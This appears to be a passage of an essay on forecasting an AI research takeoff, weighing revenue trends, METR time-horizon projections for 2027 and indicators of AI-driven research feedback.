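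A total can also accelerate without any feedback if its faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share was rising. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. The total can never grow faster than tenfold a year.

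Naam risks repeating the mistake of the lithography experts, who assumed the obstacles they could see were permanent. The agents of 2026 have low success rates on messy work, but later ones may do better, and OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and could do so again. Similarly, METR's finding about judgement is a good reason to doubt that AI can already replace researchers, but a weak reason to think it won't by 2028.

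Both sides can also confuse what AI can do with how it is used. The forecast about white-collar work concerns what AI could do, but companies may take years to reorganise around it, as factory owners did with electric motors. Conversely, an agent may fail at OpenAI because nobody gave it the background a colleague would have. That failure is weak evidence of how well it could improve a training method when the goal is clear.

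### What 2027 could show

Time horizons alone may not settle the question within a year. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Returns to 7 months | About 3 working weeks |
| Stays at 3.6 months | 10 weeks |
| Starts at 3.6 months and shrinks by 13% with each doubling | 17 weeks |

A return to the old pace should be easy to see, if METR can find enough long tasks. A steady fast pace and the start of a takeoff would be harder to tell apart, because 10 weeks and 17 weeks differ by a factor of 1.7, which is less than the possible error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

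Observations of the feedback itself would be more informative:

- **Computation.** If a company's research computation grows more slowly and its models keep improving at the new pace, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If progress slows at once, AI was contributing less than METR thought.
- **Productivity per index point.** Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15%. Companies could measure this by timing similar research projects with successive models, which would be better evidence than surveys or lines of code.
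- **Ordinary research tasks.** OpenAI's success rate should pass 70% by mid-2027 if the recent pace continues. It would help to publish results for a fixed set of tasks, with the impossible ones removed.
- **Judgement.** A takeoff becomes much more likely if METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or if agents begin to choose research directions that turn out well.

*AI 2027* puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, and the group's model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February. If at the end of 2027 companies still depend on human researchers to choose and judge experiments, the November update will have been too early, but a delay of a year or two would not show that the feedback is too weak.
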